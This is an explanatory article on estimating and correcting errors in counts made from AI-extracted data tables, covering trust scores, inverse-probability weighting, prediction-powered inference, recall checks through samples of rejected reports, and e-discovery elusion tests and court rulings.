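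Disagreement between models is still a good reason to open a source. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* describes a test in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 extracted data from orthopaedic studies. At least one of them was right in more than 90% of the fields about outcomes, but in only about 84% of those about the details of surgery. Most of the errors were small omissions. Some research teams let a third model settle disagreements. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, did this for 1,521 disagreements. It states that two AI judges aren't equivalent to two independent human extractors, and it describes its agreement figures as measures of consistency.

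An AI checker is therefore best for finding rows to repair. Before anyone uses its verdicts to estimate an error rate, a person has to measure how often the checker is wrong on a random sample of rows from the same table.

### Steering the check to doubtful rows

A trust score estimates how likely a cell or row is to be correct, so that people can check the lowest-scoring ones first. Goh and Mueller, of the software company Cleanlab, designed CONSTRUCT, which has a model examine each row in five separate calls. In some calls the model rates the row as a whole, in some it rates every cell, and in some it lists suspicious cells before rating the row. CONSTRUCT then averages the results.

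It combines cell scores into a row score using the harmonic mean, which stays low if any cell is bad. In one example, an invoice was dated February 12, but the extracted date was February 31 and the extracted amount was off by 50 cents. The four cells scored 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their ordinary average is 0.54, while their harmonic mean is about 0.10.

Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC on all four of Goh and Mueller's datasets, although it relied on GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model than some of those it checked. Evidence from outside the model's judgement seems to help a great deal. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of financial documents, the model's confidence and its consistency across repeated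 runs had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.74. Adding signals from text recognition, page layout and validation rules raised this to between 0.91 and 0.99.

A value with a high confidence score can still be wrong. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), values scoring above 0.85 agreed with experts more than 95% of the time, and those between 0.70 and 0.85 about 85% of the time. That is useful for sorting insurance claims, but if every funding cell scored above 0.85 and 4% were wrong, 16 of the 400 rows would be wrong. The cut-offs also may not work for other documents. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a study of reports on cyberattacks, found that they had to be reset for each collection. It also found that adding one false sentence about who did what reversed nearly all of the confident judgements it tested, and that checks by the same or another model failed in the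 same way.

Steering the check toward suspicious rows finds more errors per hour, but the rows checked don't represent the whole table. Suppose a trust score flags 40 of the 400 trials. The checker reads all 40 and finds eight errors, then reads a random 60 of the other 360 and finds one. That makes nine errors in 100 rows, but 9% is far too high an estimate for the whole table, because the checker chose 40 of those rows for looking suspicious.

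The remedy is to weight each error by the inverse of its row's chance of selection:

estimated wrong rows = the sum of 1/π over the wrong rows found

where π is the probability that the checker would draw that row. The flagged rows had a probability of 1, so their eight errors count as eight. The others had a probability of 60/360, so the one error there stands for six. The estimate is 14 wrong rows, or 3.5%. It is still rough, since the second part rests on a single error. With 95% confidence, the hypergeometric formula limits the wrong rows among the 360 to 25, which would make 33 in all.

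Auditors have long sampled with unequal probabilities on purpose. In dollar-unit sampling, which the National Academies trace to Stringer's work at Deloitte, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded value, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. A check of a claim about patient numbers could use the same method, giving larger trials a higher chance of selection, because an error in a trial of 3,000 people changes the total more than an error in a trial of 30.

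The weights work only if every row has some known chance of selection. If the checker had read the 40 flagged rows and stopped, the other 360 would have had no chance of selection, and no formula could estimate their errors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' 1983 guide to audit sampling gives a similar example. A company bought $2 million of equipment and other assets, with $1.6 million in five purchases and the rest in 400 small ones. An auditor can examine the five large purchases in full, but this provides no evidence about the other 400, which need a sample of their own or some other test.

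## Correcting the count with the checked sample

A random check can put a limit on the share of wrong rows and show whether the errors make the count too high or too low. The checker can use this result to correct the count.

### How row errors move a share

Two rates describe how well an extractor handles a yes-or-no field. Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" rows that it marks "yes", and specificity is the share of true "no" rows that it marks "no". The "yes" rows in the table are the true ones it caught plus the false ones it added:

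observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a charity funded 10% of the 400 trials, and the extractor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 36 of the 40 charity-funded trials and wrongly adds 18 of the other 360. The table then shows 54 charity-funded trials, or 13.5%, although 94.5% of its rows are right. The count is more than a third too high because the extractor wrongly adds 18 trials and misses only 4. Its error rate is lower for trials that a charity didn't fund, but there are nine times as many of them.

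The same extractor has a different effect on other shares.

| True share | Share in the table | Rows that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 94.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 93.3% |
| 52% | 49.2% | 92.4% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 90.5% |

Errors cancel when there are as many false "yes" rows as false "no" rows. For this extractor, that happens when the true share is one third, so the count is exact even though one row in 15 is wrong. The count overstates lower shares and understates higher ones, enough to turn a true majority of 52% into a minority. An extractor with the same sensitivity but no false "yes" rows would have higher accuracy, but its count would put the 52% at 46.8% because none of its errors would cancel.

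### Inverting the formula

Anyone who knows both rates can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the charity example, this gives 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Medical researchers use the correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

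The checker has to estimate both rates from the sample. If only 10% of the trials name a charity, a sample of 100 rows contains about ten from which to estimate sensitivity. The correction can also produce an impossible result, such as −2.4% when the specificity is 95% and the observed share is 3%. As the extractor gets closer to guessing, the denominator gets closer to zero, which magnifies every error in the estimates.

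### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which machine-learning researchers introduced in 2023, doesn't need either rate. Count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, so that a false "yes" is an error of +1 and a false "no" an error of −1. Then

corrected share = share in the table − average error in the random sample

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. It remains valid however bad the AI's answers are. A poor extractor widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the result.

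Suppose a checker reads 100 of the 400 trial reports, drawn at random, and gets these results:

| | Checker: yes | Checker: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor: yes | 46 | 6 | 52 |
| Extractor: no | 2 | 46 | 48 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The average error is (6 − 2) / 100, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected share is 52% − 4% = 48%, or about 192 trials. Inverting the misclassification formula also gives 48% here, because the extractor marked the same share of rows "yes" in the sample as in the whole table. The two methods can give different results when those shares differ.

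The margin of error depends on how much the errors vary from row to row. Their variance is the average squared error minus the square of the average error, or 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The 95% margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.0784 / 100 × (1 − 100/400)) = 0.048

or about 5 points. The factor in brackets narrows the margin because the checker has already read a quarter of the table. If the checker ignored the AI and used only the 100 human readings, the estimate would again be 48%, but the variance would be 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496 and the margin about 8.5 points. Human answers are split almost evenly between 0 and 1, while 92 of the 100 errors are zero.

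*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this gain as an effective sample size, the number of human readings that would give the same margin without the AI. In this example, the checker read 100 reports, and the effective sample size is about 206.

The corrected range of 43% to 53% no longer supports the claim that "a majority of trials name a funder", but it doesn't refute it. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 260 readings if the error rates stayed the same. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this kind of planning, and warns that treating the AI's labels as correct leads people to choose samples that are too small.

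Repairing the eight wrong rows lowers the count from 208 to 204, which is still a majority, but leaves the other 300 rows uncorrected. At the same error rates, those rows contain 12 more false "yes" cells than false "no" cells, and subtracting that difference brings the count to 192.

### Why only the checked sample adds uncertainty

Chen and colleagues give a variance with two terms:

variance = p(1 − p) / n + variance of the errors / m

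Here p is the share of rows that the AI marks "yes", n is the number of rows that only the AI read, and m is the number that a person also checked. The first term is there because the formula treats all the rows as a sample from a larger population, and another sample would have a different share of "yes" rows.

A table with a row for every source in the set has no such uncertainty. The extractor marked exactly 208 of the 400 trials "yes", so the first term disappears, and the only unknown is how many of the unchecked rows are wrong. If the 400 trials were a random sample from a larger set, and the claim were about that set, the margin would grow from about 5 points to about 7.

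### When the AI's answers help

A tuned version of prediction-powered inference decides how much weight to give the AI:

corrected share = checker's share in the sample + λ × (extractor's share in the table − extractor's share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 uses the human readings alone. The best λ for the trial example is about 0.84, but it narrows the margin only from 4.8 to 4.6 points.

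Tuning matters more when the extractor is poor. If a field is "yes" for half of the sources and the errors are balanced, the plain correction becomes less precise than the human readings alone once more than a quarter of the rows are wrong. If the field is "yes" for only 10% of the sources, the threshold is 9%. Tuning prevents most of this loss, but it can't make uninformative answers useful. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the tuned correction gained little on a test where the models' preferences were weakly correlated with people's.

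Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, even plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than inverting the misclassification formula. For yes-or-no values, the tuned version reaches the theoretical minimum variance, so it is the natural choice when the checked rows are a random sample of the table. When they aren't, inversion can work better, as one of the cases below shows.

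### Comparing groups

Suppose half of the 400 trials test drugs and half test other treatments, and 50% of the reports in each group name a funder. The extractor never marks a false "yes", but it finds 95% of the funders in drug trials and only 75% in the others, perhaps because the funding note is more often in a supplement. The table then shows a funder for 47.5% of the drug trials and 37.5% of the others, a ten-point difference caused entirely by the extractor's misses.

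Correcting both groups by their average error adds 7.5 points to each share, so the gap between them stays at ten points. Inverting the formula with the average sensitivity of 85% widens the gap to nearly 12 points. The checker has to estimate the errors separately for each group, which leaves fewer checked rows per group and a wider margin of error.

Design-based supervised learning, a method that Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the correction to comparisons and regressions. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give the core of it as an adjusted value for each row:

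adjusted value = AI's value + (checker's value − AI's value) / π

where π is again the probability that the checker would draw the row. Rows that nobody checked keep the AI's value. In the trial table, π is 100/400, so each error counts four times. A false "yes" becomes 1 − 4 = −3, and a false "no" becomes 0 + 4 = 4. These values look odd for single rows, but their total is 208 − 24 + 8 = 192, the same as before. An analyst can then compare the averages of the adjusted values in any two groups, or put them into a regression.

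The method allows unequal sampling, as long as every row has a known chance of selection above zero. It also uses the human labels to improve the AI's values before correcting them, for example by using the type of trial to predict where the extractor misses funders.

Wang and Li tested these corrections with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protest events. The learned correction gave more accurate regression results than the same number of human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With the models' probabilities as input, it reduced the typical error by 8% to 21%. Simply subtracting the errors in yes-or-no labels was less reliable. On the comments and protest reports, it did worse than human labels alone with every model, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly.

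They also found that asking a model for a probability, such as a 70% chance that a comment is hate speech, worked better than keeping only its most likely answer. Using the probability reduced the error by 3% to 21% with the plain correction and by up to 4% with the learned one. An extractor for the trial table could store such a probability next to each "yes" or "no".

On the protest reports, the uncorrected labels were more accurate than any corrected version. A correction removes bias but adds random error from the sample, and when the model is good, that error can be larger than the bias. But someone with only the raw labels can't know that they are this accurate.

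### How often AI labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 social science labelling tasks that had human labels and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

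Each hypothesis was tested in the same way with the human labels and with the AI's labels, and the conclusions were compared. The overall error rate was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. This rate gives equal weight to two groups of hypotheses, those where the human labels showed a difference and those where they showed none. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

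In one task, even labels with an F1 score of 96% led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. The format and detail of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. Yet someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one.

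The researchers then tested ways to prevent these errors with human labels. Replacing the AI's labels with human ones wherever they existed, without correcting the rest, left false positives at 30% to 38%. Repairing only the eight wrong rows in the trial table is the same kind of partial correction. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that chooses texts for people to label based partly on the model's confidence, reduced false positives to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially.

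However, the corrections missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, up to 60 percentage points more. With so few human labels, an accurate margin of error is often wider than the difference being measured. Using 100 human labels alone gave about 10% false positives, and using 1,000 alone reduced the overall error rate to about 20%, better on average than any method that included AI labels.

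That result seems to conflict with Wang and Li, who found that the learned correction beat human labels alone. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies included Qwen3-32B. A more likely reason is that Wang and Li measured how far each estimate was from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues measured whether it fell on the same side of a threshold as the result from human labels. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the AI's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues' measure counts a contradiction, although the estimates may be almost the same. So the 31% overstates how often the AI's labels gave a seriously different result. For a count, the size of the error is usually the more useful measure, unless the claim itself depends on a threshold such as "a majority".

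### Two cases from late 2026

In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used prediction-powered inference on 17.7 million German tweets. They had Qwen3-32B label each tweet as antagonising an opponent, criticising one, or neither, and labelled 1,000 random tweets themselves.

Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, inverted the misclassification formula. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 29,238 speakers as officials or members of the public from the audio of 1,565 local government meetings in five US cities. Research assistants labelled 1,761 speakers for comparison, which gave a sensitivity of 77.7% and a specificity of 94.1% for members of the public.

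| Measure | Raw share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonising tweets, all | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| Antagonising tweets, left-leaning accounts | 28.9% | 28.4% |
| Antagonising tweets, right-leaning accounts | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Antagonising tweets, accounts in neither camp | 26.8% | 18.9% |
| Critical tweets, all | 16.8% | 21.1% |
| Public speakers, all cities | 29.9% | 33.4% |
| Public speakers, Brockton | 13.4% | 10.4% |
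| Public speakers, Jersey City | 41.4% | 49.4% |
| Public share of speaking time, all cities | 18.7% | 22.2% |

A model can label more accurately and still produce a more biased count, as it did with the tweets. In the sample of 1,000, it made 165 errors on antagonism, but 90 were false "yes" labels and 75 were false "no" labels, so most of them cancelled out. It made only 147 errors on criticism, but 95 were false "no" labels, so the correction was nearly three times as large.

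Pournaki and Olbrich corrected the figure for each political camp separately. Subtracting the overall error of 1.5 points from every figure would have lowered the one for right-leaning accounts, which needed to go up. It would also have removed only a small part of the error for accounts in neither camp, whose figure was almost 8 points too high. The margin of error for all tweets is about 2.5 points and comes almost entirely from the sample of 1,000 checked tweets. Resampling the 17.7 million machine labels, a common way to estimate uncertainty, would have given a margin of 0.02 points because it treats every label as correct.

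In the council meetings, the correction raised most of the shares but lowered Brockton's. With these error rates, false "public" and false "official" labels cancel out when the true share is about 21%, and only Brockton's is below that. The correction also widened the gap between Brockton and Jersey City from 28 points to 39. If two groups have the same error rates, misclassification shrinks the difference between them, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.72 here.

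Inversion suited this study because the labelled speakers were not a random sample. The team had deliberately included meetings with a lot of public comment, so 39% of the labelled speakers were members of the public. Subtracting the average error in that sample would have given 35.1% instead of 33.4%, because the sample contained too many of the people the model tends to miss. Inversion works even when the sample has the wrong mix of speakers, as long as the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample as in the full collection.

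Liu and colleagues tested that assumption across time, and it failed. Weighted by speaking time, sensitivity was 57% before the pandemic, 77% during it and 64% afterwards. Corrected with separate rates for each period, the public's share of speaking time fell from 38.0% before the pandemic to 16.7% during it, while the raw figures showed a fall from 23.9% to 15.7%. A single pair of rates for all years would have put the fall at about 12 points instead of 21. Pournaki and Olbrich used a single correction for every month when they reported that antagonism rose from 28% to 37%, so a change in the model's errors over time could account for part of that rise.

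### Which rows people should read

When human time is limited, a rule from survey sampling indicates where to spend it. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, apply it to several AI-assisted estimates that share one budget. The number of human labels for each estimate should be proportional to

√(importance × variance of the remaining errors / cost per label)

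The number of labels for each field should be proportional to the square root of its error variance, so a field with four times the variance should get twice as many labels. The variance is unknown at the start, so Ye and colleagues designed a method that estimates it from the labels as they come in. Compared with an equal split, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels for the same accuracy in simulations, but at most 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions.

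The gain is also modest in the trial table. The extractor's "yes" rows have more errors than its "no" rows, so the rule would assign about 63 of the 100 readings to the "yes" rows and 37 to the others. When each group is weighted by its size, the margin falls from 4.8 to about 4.4 points, so an ordinary random sample is nearly as good and simpler.

How human checks are allocated matters much more when some rows add more to the total than others. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimated how much of $126.4 billion in private grants to US universities was for research, based on the short descriptions in tax filings. Many grants share the same wording. Those described only as "Education" add up to $13.9 billion, so one wrong label for that text would badly distort the total. With 100 human labels, choosing texts by both their dollar value and their predicted error reduced the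 typical error by 42% compared with choosing by dollar value alone. But when the predictions came from a poorly calibrated model, this approach did worse than choosing by dollar value.

### What the correction assumes

The checked rows have to be a random sample, as in any spot-check. The human labels also have to be right, because the correction moves the count toward whatever the checkers decided. If they tend to accept the AI's answers, they will find too few errors and the correction will be too small. In Koomullil's study, eight ways of predicting the labels gave raw totals for research between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion, and after correction they agreed to within $0.4 billion. But three people had labelled the sample under the same codebook, and switching from one person's labels to another's moved the total by up to $3.93 billion. That is 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval,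 which doesn't account for this disagreement. The two experts who labelled the tweets disagreed on 256 of 1,000 before discussing them, and the model differed from their final labels on 241.

The source set, the codebook and the table must not change between the check and the correction. Even then, the correction can't account for trials that screening wrongly rejected or for a bad definition in the codebook.

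## Finding sources that should have had a row

Every check so far starts with a row and goes back to its source, so none can reveal a report that never got a row. If the trial table had 400 correct rows but lacked 50 eligible trials, someone could compare every row with its report and find no errors.

Auditors deal with this by testing in both directions. To check whether the sales in a ledger happened, they pick entries and look for the document behind each one, which they call vouching. To check for missing sales, they start with the shipping documents and look for each one in the ledger, which they call tracing. Paragraph 17 of the PCAOB's sampling standard, the source of the shipping example, also suggests sampling a company's later payments to find purchases it never recorded as debts. Paragraph 11 gives an example of testing in the wrong direction with receivables, the money that customers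 owe: "confirming recorded receivables cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables."

For the trial table, the right starting point depends on where a trial dropped out.

| Step | How a trial can drop out | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The report is in a database that the search didn't cover | Outside the 5,000 candidates |
| Screening | The system rejects a trial because its abstract doesn't mention random assignment | The 4,600 rejected reports |
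| Opening the file | The report is a scan with no readable text | The list of accepted reports |
| Extraction | The call to the model fails and nobody repeats it | The list of accepted reports |

### Matching reports to rows

Code can find most unreadable and skipped reports without anyone reading them. Each report needs an identifier from the moment the search finds it, and the pipeline has to keep a list of the reports that screening accepted. A short query then returns every accepted report that has no row:

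```
SELECT a.report_id
FROM accepted AS a
LEFT JOIN trials AS t ON t.report_id = a.report_id
WHERE t.report_id IS NULL;
```

A table can have 400 rows for 400 accepted reports even though one report has two rows and another has none, so comparing totals isn't enough. The accepted and rejected lists together should also contain all 5,000 candidates, because a report on neither list dropped out without a decision.

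Scanned files are harder to catch. An extractor that receives an empty page may still return a row with "not reported" in every field, and the identifiers will match. It helps to store the number of characters the extractor received for each report, and to open any report with far fewer than the rest.

### Sampling the rejected reports

Code can't tell whether screening was right to reject a report, so someone has to read some of the rejected ones. For an excluded-set sample, the checker draws reports at random from all 4,600, reads each one in full and applies the written inclusion criteria. If a report is eligible, the checker also makes sure that its trial isn't already in the table under another report. Then

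missed trials = rejected reports × eligible reports in the sample / sample size

recall = trials in the table / (trials in the table + missed trials)

Recall here means the share of eligible trials that have a row. If 3 of 300 reports sampled from the 4,600 without a row are eligible, about 46 trials are missing (4,600 × 3 / 300), and recall is about 90% (400 / 446). This assumes all 400 trials in the table belong there.

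The estimate is rough because it depends on three reports. Finding two instead of three would have put recall at 93%, and finding four would have put it at 87%. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 300 runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, which corresponds to 10 to 133 missed trials, or a recall of roughly 75% to 98%.

A recall of 90% isn't enough to confirm this majority. If none of the 46 missed trials names a funder, the share falls to 208 out of 446, or 47%. At least 16 of them would have to name one to keep the share above half. If the missed trials name a funder as often as the others do, the share stays at 52%, but that can't be assumed. Older trials in the Irish study were less likely to report their funding, so a screening system that tended to miss older reports would also tend to miss trials that name no funder.

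The checker can see whether the three trials in the sample name a funder. Each one stands for about 15 missed trials (4,600 / 300), which gives a corrected share:

| Trials in the sample that name a funder | Estimated share for all 446 trials |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 46.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 50.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 53.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 57.0% |

A sample of 300 is far too small to settle the claim, because a single report can move the estimate across the 50% mark. Sixteen missed trials could be enough to remove the majority, and ruling out that many with 95% confidence would mean reading about 785 rejected reports and finding no eligible ones.

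A second AI system, preferably with a different model and prompt, can reduce the number of missed trials before anyone draws the random sample. It screens all 4,600 rejected reports again, and a person reads every report it would accept. The sample then comes from the reports that both systems rejected. Sampling is still necessary because different models often make the same mistakes.

If the sample finds too many eligible reports, whoever runs the pipeline has to find out why screening rejected them, change the instructions, screen all the rejected reports again and draw a new sample. In the example, only adding the three reports from the sample to the table would leave about 43 other trials missing.

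### The dispute over elusion tests

Lawyers have the most experience with this kind of sample, and they disagree about it. In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Companies with millions of files often use technology-assisted review, in which software ranks the documents, people read the highest-ranked ones, and the software updates the ranking from their decisions. The reviewers stop when they are finding few relevant documents. An elusion test is a random sample of the documents that nobody read.

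Lilith Bat-Leah defends the test in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article for ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence. She also shows that its result is easy to misread. In her example, reviewers find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383 from 100,000 unread ones, which suggests that 400 to 3,000 of the unread documents are relevant. If the review has already found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is at least 91%. If it has found only 4,000, the same sample result means recall could be as low as 57%. Reviewers therefore need to convert a low error rate among the unread documents to recall before they can tell how complete the review is.

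Bat-Leah recommends choosing the sample size to suit the recall target. For the review that found 4,000 documents, a sample of 1,078 with no more than seven relevant ones would show a recall of at least 75%. A random sample of the whole collection would need around 5,000 documents to estimate recall to within five percentage points, because most of them would be irrelevant.

Critics object that the test treats every decision by the human reviewers as correct. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs in several large lawsuits, gives an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers read one million of five million documents and mark 250,000 as relevant. A sample of the four million unread documents suggests that 80,000 of those are relevant too, so recall appears to be 76%. But samples of the documents they read show that 25,000 of the 250,000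 weren't relevant and 300,000 of the 750,000 they rejected were. The reviewers therefore found 225,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, a true recall of 37%.

Wrongly rejecting 40% of 750,000 documents would be very poor performance, but large gaps also occur in practice. Forrest quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test put recall at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, and the estimate fell to 64%. According to the study, the elusion test couldn't detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected.

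Forrest prefers stratified validation, which takes separate samples from the accepted documents, the documents that people read and rejected, and the unread ones. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues compared an elusion test with a fuller test of this kind. Their documents came from a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurance company, and the reviewers were experienced barristers. The table shows a commercial tool's recall in the six document categories where they ran both tests.

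| Category | Fuller test | Elusion test, same reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

When the original reviewers did the elusion test, it gave a higher recall estimate than the fuller test in five of the six categories. Using other reviewers didn't reliably lower the estimate, though in one category where the team ran only elusion tests, the original reviewers' answers implied a recall of 89% and the other reviewers' implied 15%.

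Two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, had developed a rival tool, and the fuller test also counted relevant documents that only their tool had found. The fuller test's results aren't a fixed standard either. Forrest quotes a 2024 companion paper by the same team, in which the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 points in five categories. For category 3, that paper seems to put the fuller test's result at 69%, not 88%.

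Harbison and colleagues blame much of the overstatement on the reviewers' incentives. Reviewers know that the documents in an elusion sample have already been passed over, and each relevant one they find makes the review look worse. One category had an ambiguous definition, so they could justify rejecting almost everything, and the two elusion tests estimated recall at 98% and 100%.

The remedy is to hide the earlier decisions. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that an estimate of recall is valid only if the people judging relevance are independent of the process under test, and they mix blinded judgements into the review itself. For the trials, someone could shuffle the 300 rejected reports with 100 accepted ones and remove the system's verdicts before anyone judges them. Judging the accepted reports would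 also show how many of them don't belong in the table.

Part of the lawyers' dispute doesn't affect the trial example, because the AI system decided on all 5,000 reports and the random sample is drawn from all 4,600 it rejected. But many pipelines screen in stages. If a quick look at titles removed 4,000 reports and a full reading removed another 600, a sample of only the 4,000 would leave out the other 600, which is the same gap an elusion test has.

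Defenders of simpler tests reply that the cost of checking must be proportionate to the stakes. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, write that no review is perfect and that perfection isn't the standard. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. Even so, the paper recommends a single sample across the whole collection when a review combines several methods, which is close to what the critics want.

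### Two rulings from the summer of 2026

Some courts had already required the fuller kind of validation. Forrest describes orders rejecting proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone in lawsuits over Uber passengers' safety and over insulin prices. He advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both.

Two rulings in separate cases from the summer of 2026 were more favourable to the companies producing documents. Only one is known to involve an AI reviewer.

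That case is *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by LinkedIn subscribers in California. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings and let a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, decide which of the remaining documents were relevant. People checked samples of its decisions. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human checkers. The court refused at the start of July because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific gap in what LinkedIn had produced, and the number of documents, 204,444, wasn't a sufficient reason to grant the request.

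ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the company holding the rejected documents can measure how many of them are relevant, but its opponent has to show that something is missing before it can see the figures. The LinkedIn order doesn't bind other courts. A day later, another order from the same district required Uber to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant, according to Josh Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. Parties can also agree in advance to share such figures. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* notes that the two sides in a case involving the chip company Cerebras agreed to disclose almost exactly what the LinkedIn plaintiffs couldn't get.

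The other ruling came on August 19 from a federal court in Washington, DC, in *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation*. Michael Berman, in *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied*, explains that both sides had accepted a random sample of the documents marked irrelevant. The plaintiffs wanted two more samples, one from the documents marked relevant and one from those the defendants had left out before the review began. The court refused both. It reasoned that rereading relevant documents can't reveal missing ones, and that the parties had already agreed to sample the left-out documents at an earlier stage, so the plaintiffs were asking for a second check of them.

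These rulings are a poor guide for publishing a count. The Washington court noted that the rules don't forbid handing over too many documents. But in a count, a trial that doesn't belong in the table changes the total, so the accepted reports need to be sampled too. Someone publishing a count can also avoid the problem in the LinkedIn case by releasing the list of rejected reports, with the reason for each rejection, so that any reader can draw a sample.

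### How accurate AI screening is

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, a 2026 law review article, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested the same kind of tool that LinkedIn used. They ran Relativity aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter and compared its decisions with those of human reviewers. Relativity aiR found 89% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents it selected were relevant. The results varied with the type of document.

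If screening for the trial table were equally accurate, 340 of the 400 accepted trials would be eligible, 60 would not, and about 42 eligible trials would have been rejected. The true total would be about 382, close to 400 despite about 102 wrong decisions. The 52% could be badly wrong if the 60 ineligible trials name funders more often than the 42 missing ones.

Ahmadia and colleagues cite a higher figure from a 2025 magazine article by the lawyer Lea Malani Bays, which says early studies suggest generative AI can identify over 95% of relevant documents. At 95% recall, a table of 400 eligible trials would be missing about 21 others, still more than the 16 that could remove the majority.

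All these figures depend on human decisions. In the Irish case, pairs of barristers given the same briefing agreed on 97% of shared documents in one category but only 56% in another review. Lawyers' requests are often vague, so a rule such as "a randomised trial in adults" may be easier for both people and AI to apply. The only way to know is to measure recall on the actual candidates and criteria.

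### Trials that the search never found

Checking a sample of the excluded reports can find only reports that the search retrieved. If the search didn't cover a database, or the system read only the top search results, the trials left out are in neither the table nor the excluded set.

In the LinkedIn case, the 25 search strings removed documents before they reached the AI tool, so an elusion estimate for the tool wouldn't have counted any relevant documents among those removed. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for suggesting that only the software needs testing, and not the keyword filters. It defines recall as the share of relevant documents in the entire collection that the overall effort finds, by whatever methods. Losses at successive stages compound. In an example from Forrest, search terms that keep 50% of the relevant documents and a review that finds 70% of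 those have a combined recall of 35%.

A known-item test is the simplest way to check a search. The checker takes a list of eligible trials from another source, such as an earlier review or a specialist's files, and looks for each one among the 5,000 candidates. If 44 of 50 are there, the search found about 88% of the eligible trials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 95%. Nobody should have used the list to design the search, because the search would then have been built to find those trials. Even then, the estimate is probably too high, because trials people already know tend to be easy to find.

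With a search recall of 88% and a screening recall of 90%, the table would have only 79% of all eligible trials, or 400 of about 507. The true share that names a funder could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the missing trials names one, to 62%, if they all do.

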